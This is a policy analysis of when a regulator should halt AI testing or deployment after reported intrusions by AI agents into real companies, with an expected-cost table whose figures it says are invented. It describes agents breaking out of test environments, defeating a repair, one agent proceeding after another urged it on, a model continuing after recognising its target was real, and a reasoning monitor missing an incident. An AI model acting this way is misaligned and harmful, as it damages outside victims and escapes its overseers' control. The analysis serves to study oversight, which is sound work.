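On July 20, investigators knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but not how many further serious intrusions to expect during a full review, which might take 30 days. That number depends on whether the models are running in tests, inside the company or in products for the public.

The figures in the table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that each serious intrusion does $500 million of harm and that a halt prevents all intrusions at that level. The halt costs the same whether or not an intrusion would have happened, so halting is worthwhile if the expected number of intrusions is greater than the cost of the halt divided by $500 million.

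| What would stop for 30 days | Expected intrusions without a halt | Expected harm prevented | Cost of the halt | Break-even number of intrusions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test program | 0.5 | $250 million | $5 million | 0.01 | Halt |
| All internal use | 0.1 | $50 million | $75 million | 0.15 | Don't halt everything |
| Public deployment | 0.01 | $5 million | $100 million | 0.2 | Continue |

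The case for stopping the tests is very strong. The agents were running with reduced safeguards on very difficult tasks, some of which might have been impossible, and they had already defeated one repair. Stopping the tests would be worthwhile even if the estimate of 0.5 were ten times too high.

Inside the company, stopping every agent would cost more than the harm it was expected to prevent. But suppose OpenAI could reduce the expected number of intrusions from 0.1 to 0.02, at a cost of $5 million, by isolating the research model and stopping unmonitored agents. That would prevent $40 million of expected harm. Stopping all the other agents would cost another $70 million and prevent only $10 million more. OpenAI took a similar partial approach when it decided to isolate the research model and pause part of its training.

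The estimate for public deployment relies on a test OpenAI ran after the incident, which found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software ChatGPT normally uses. The table assumes customers give the public model twice as many comparable tasks as the testers do. The expected number of intrusions is then 0.5 × 2 / 100, or 0.01.

With these numbers, withdrawing the public model would be worthwhile only if its safeguards reduced the rate of intrusions less than fivefold, so the regulator would need evidence that they are that weak. If testers found that the safeguards only halved the rate, the expected number of intrusions would rise to 0.5, the same as in the test program. A confirmed intrusion by a public model with its normal safeguards running would also be strong evidence, since the original estimate implies only about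 a 1% chance of seeing one in a month. Even then, the regulator should first check whether blocking cybersecurity tasks or long unattended runs would be enough.

OpenAI had not published the 100-fold figure by July 20, so a regulator would have had to demand a quick test. If there was a 10% chance that the safeguards only halved the rate, leaving the public model running would have had an expected cost of about $1 million a day, compared with $3.3 million for withdrawing it. So waiting a few days for the test would have been reasonable. The regulator should also have had someone outside OpenAI repeat the test under other conditions, because businesses that build their own agents on the model may not have all of ChatGPT's protections.

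Agents that influence each other could also change the result. In OpenAI's tests, at least one agent that had questioned an attack went ahead after another told it to proceed. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green's warning that personal agents connected through email, chat and shared documents have the ingredients for a worm, a program that spreads itself from one computer to another. Green does not report an actual attack. But if investigators found agents belonging to different customers spreading harmful instructions, the regulator could no longer estimate the danger by counting each agent's tasks separately.

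### Estimating whether an agent will do it again

Anthropic re-created parts of the incidents to see how its models would behave. In a simulated exercise that had no permitted solution, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

These rates apply only once an agent is in that unusual situation. Suppose a fault in the test environment creates the situation once in every 1,000 runs. In 10,000 runs, Mythos 5 would be expected to cause eight harmful incidents and a newer model three. If engineers made the fault ten times rarer, the expected number for Mythos 5 would fall below one. In this example, repairing the environment prevents more harm than switching to a newer model, which supports a halt until someone has verified the repair.

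The incidents are also weaker evidence about Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public, than about Mythos 5. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cybersecurity filters would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth, but trusted organizations use Mythos 5 without those filters. The incidents therefore support tighter conditions for Mythos 5 more than they support withdrawing Fable 5. At the end of August, Anthropic said it was preparing safety practices for those organizations.

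A regulator should ask whether a safeguard would have caught the actual incident, not just whether one exists. OpenAI found that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic found that a similar monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. But Anthropic's monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught such behavior.

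### Whether repeated incidents justify a common halt

By September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all confirmed intrusions by their models. This pattern arguably calls for an industry-wide halt. Developers found several of the incidents months late, and some victims never noticed, so there may be others. Halting only the companies that disclose incidents would also discourage companies from looking for them. Anthropic searched its records voluntarily, and its rivals would be less likely to do the same if it meant losing their products.

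A company that pauses alone may also fall behind its competitors. Anthropic said in its August post that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". A shared pause would spread the burden more evenly, but companies might also support one to stop their competitors.

One objection to halting all advanced models is that a halt should follow evidence about each system. The incidents are also less independent than they look, because Anthropic, Meta and Google all used Irregular, and the same kind of fault exposed their models to the internet. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the errors at Meta and Anthropic with OpenAI's case, in which an agent found its own way out. A regulator who counted each company's disclosure as separate confirmation would overstate the evidence that all advanced models are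 dangerous.

The models got online through the same fault but then behaved differently. Google's model stopped once it recognized that it had reached real companies. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and continued. An unreleased Anthropic model stopped, but when researchers restarted it from earlier points in the same run, it usually kept attacking. If models from a single developer behave this differently, an incident at one company is weak evidence about another company's product.

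A common halt by all developers is also less useful here than against criminals who can switch to a rival model. When the agent itself causes the harm, stopping one developer's tests prevents the intrusions those tests would cause, whatever its rivals do. If every public model went offline together, customers would also have no substitute.

The regulator can match the scope of a common halt to the cause the systems share. By July 30, there was good reason to suspect that other developers using Irregular's test environment had the same problem. That suspicion would have justified stopping all testing there until someone checked its internet connections, even without a finding about any particular model. This halt would have covered Meta and Google before either had confirmed an incident. Withdrawing every public model would have required much more, such as evidence that several developers'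 safeguards failed in the same way.

Even a halt limited to testing can be dangerous if developers keep releasing models, because they use these tests to learn how well a model can hack and which safeguards it needs. The order should therefore also block the release of any new model that has not completed its tests.
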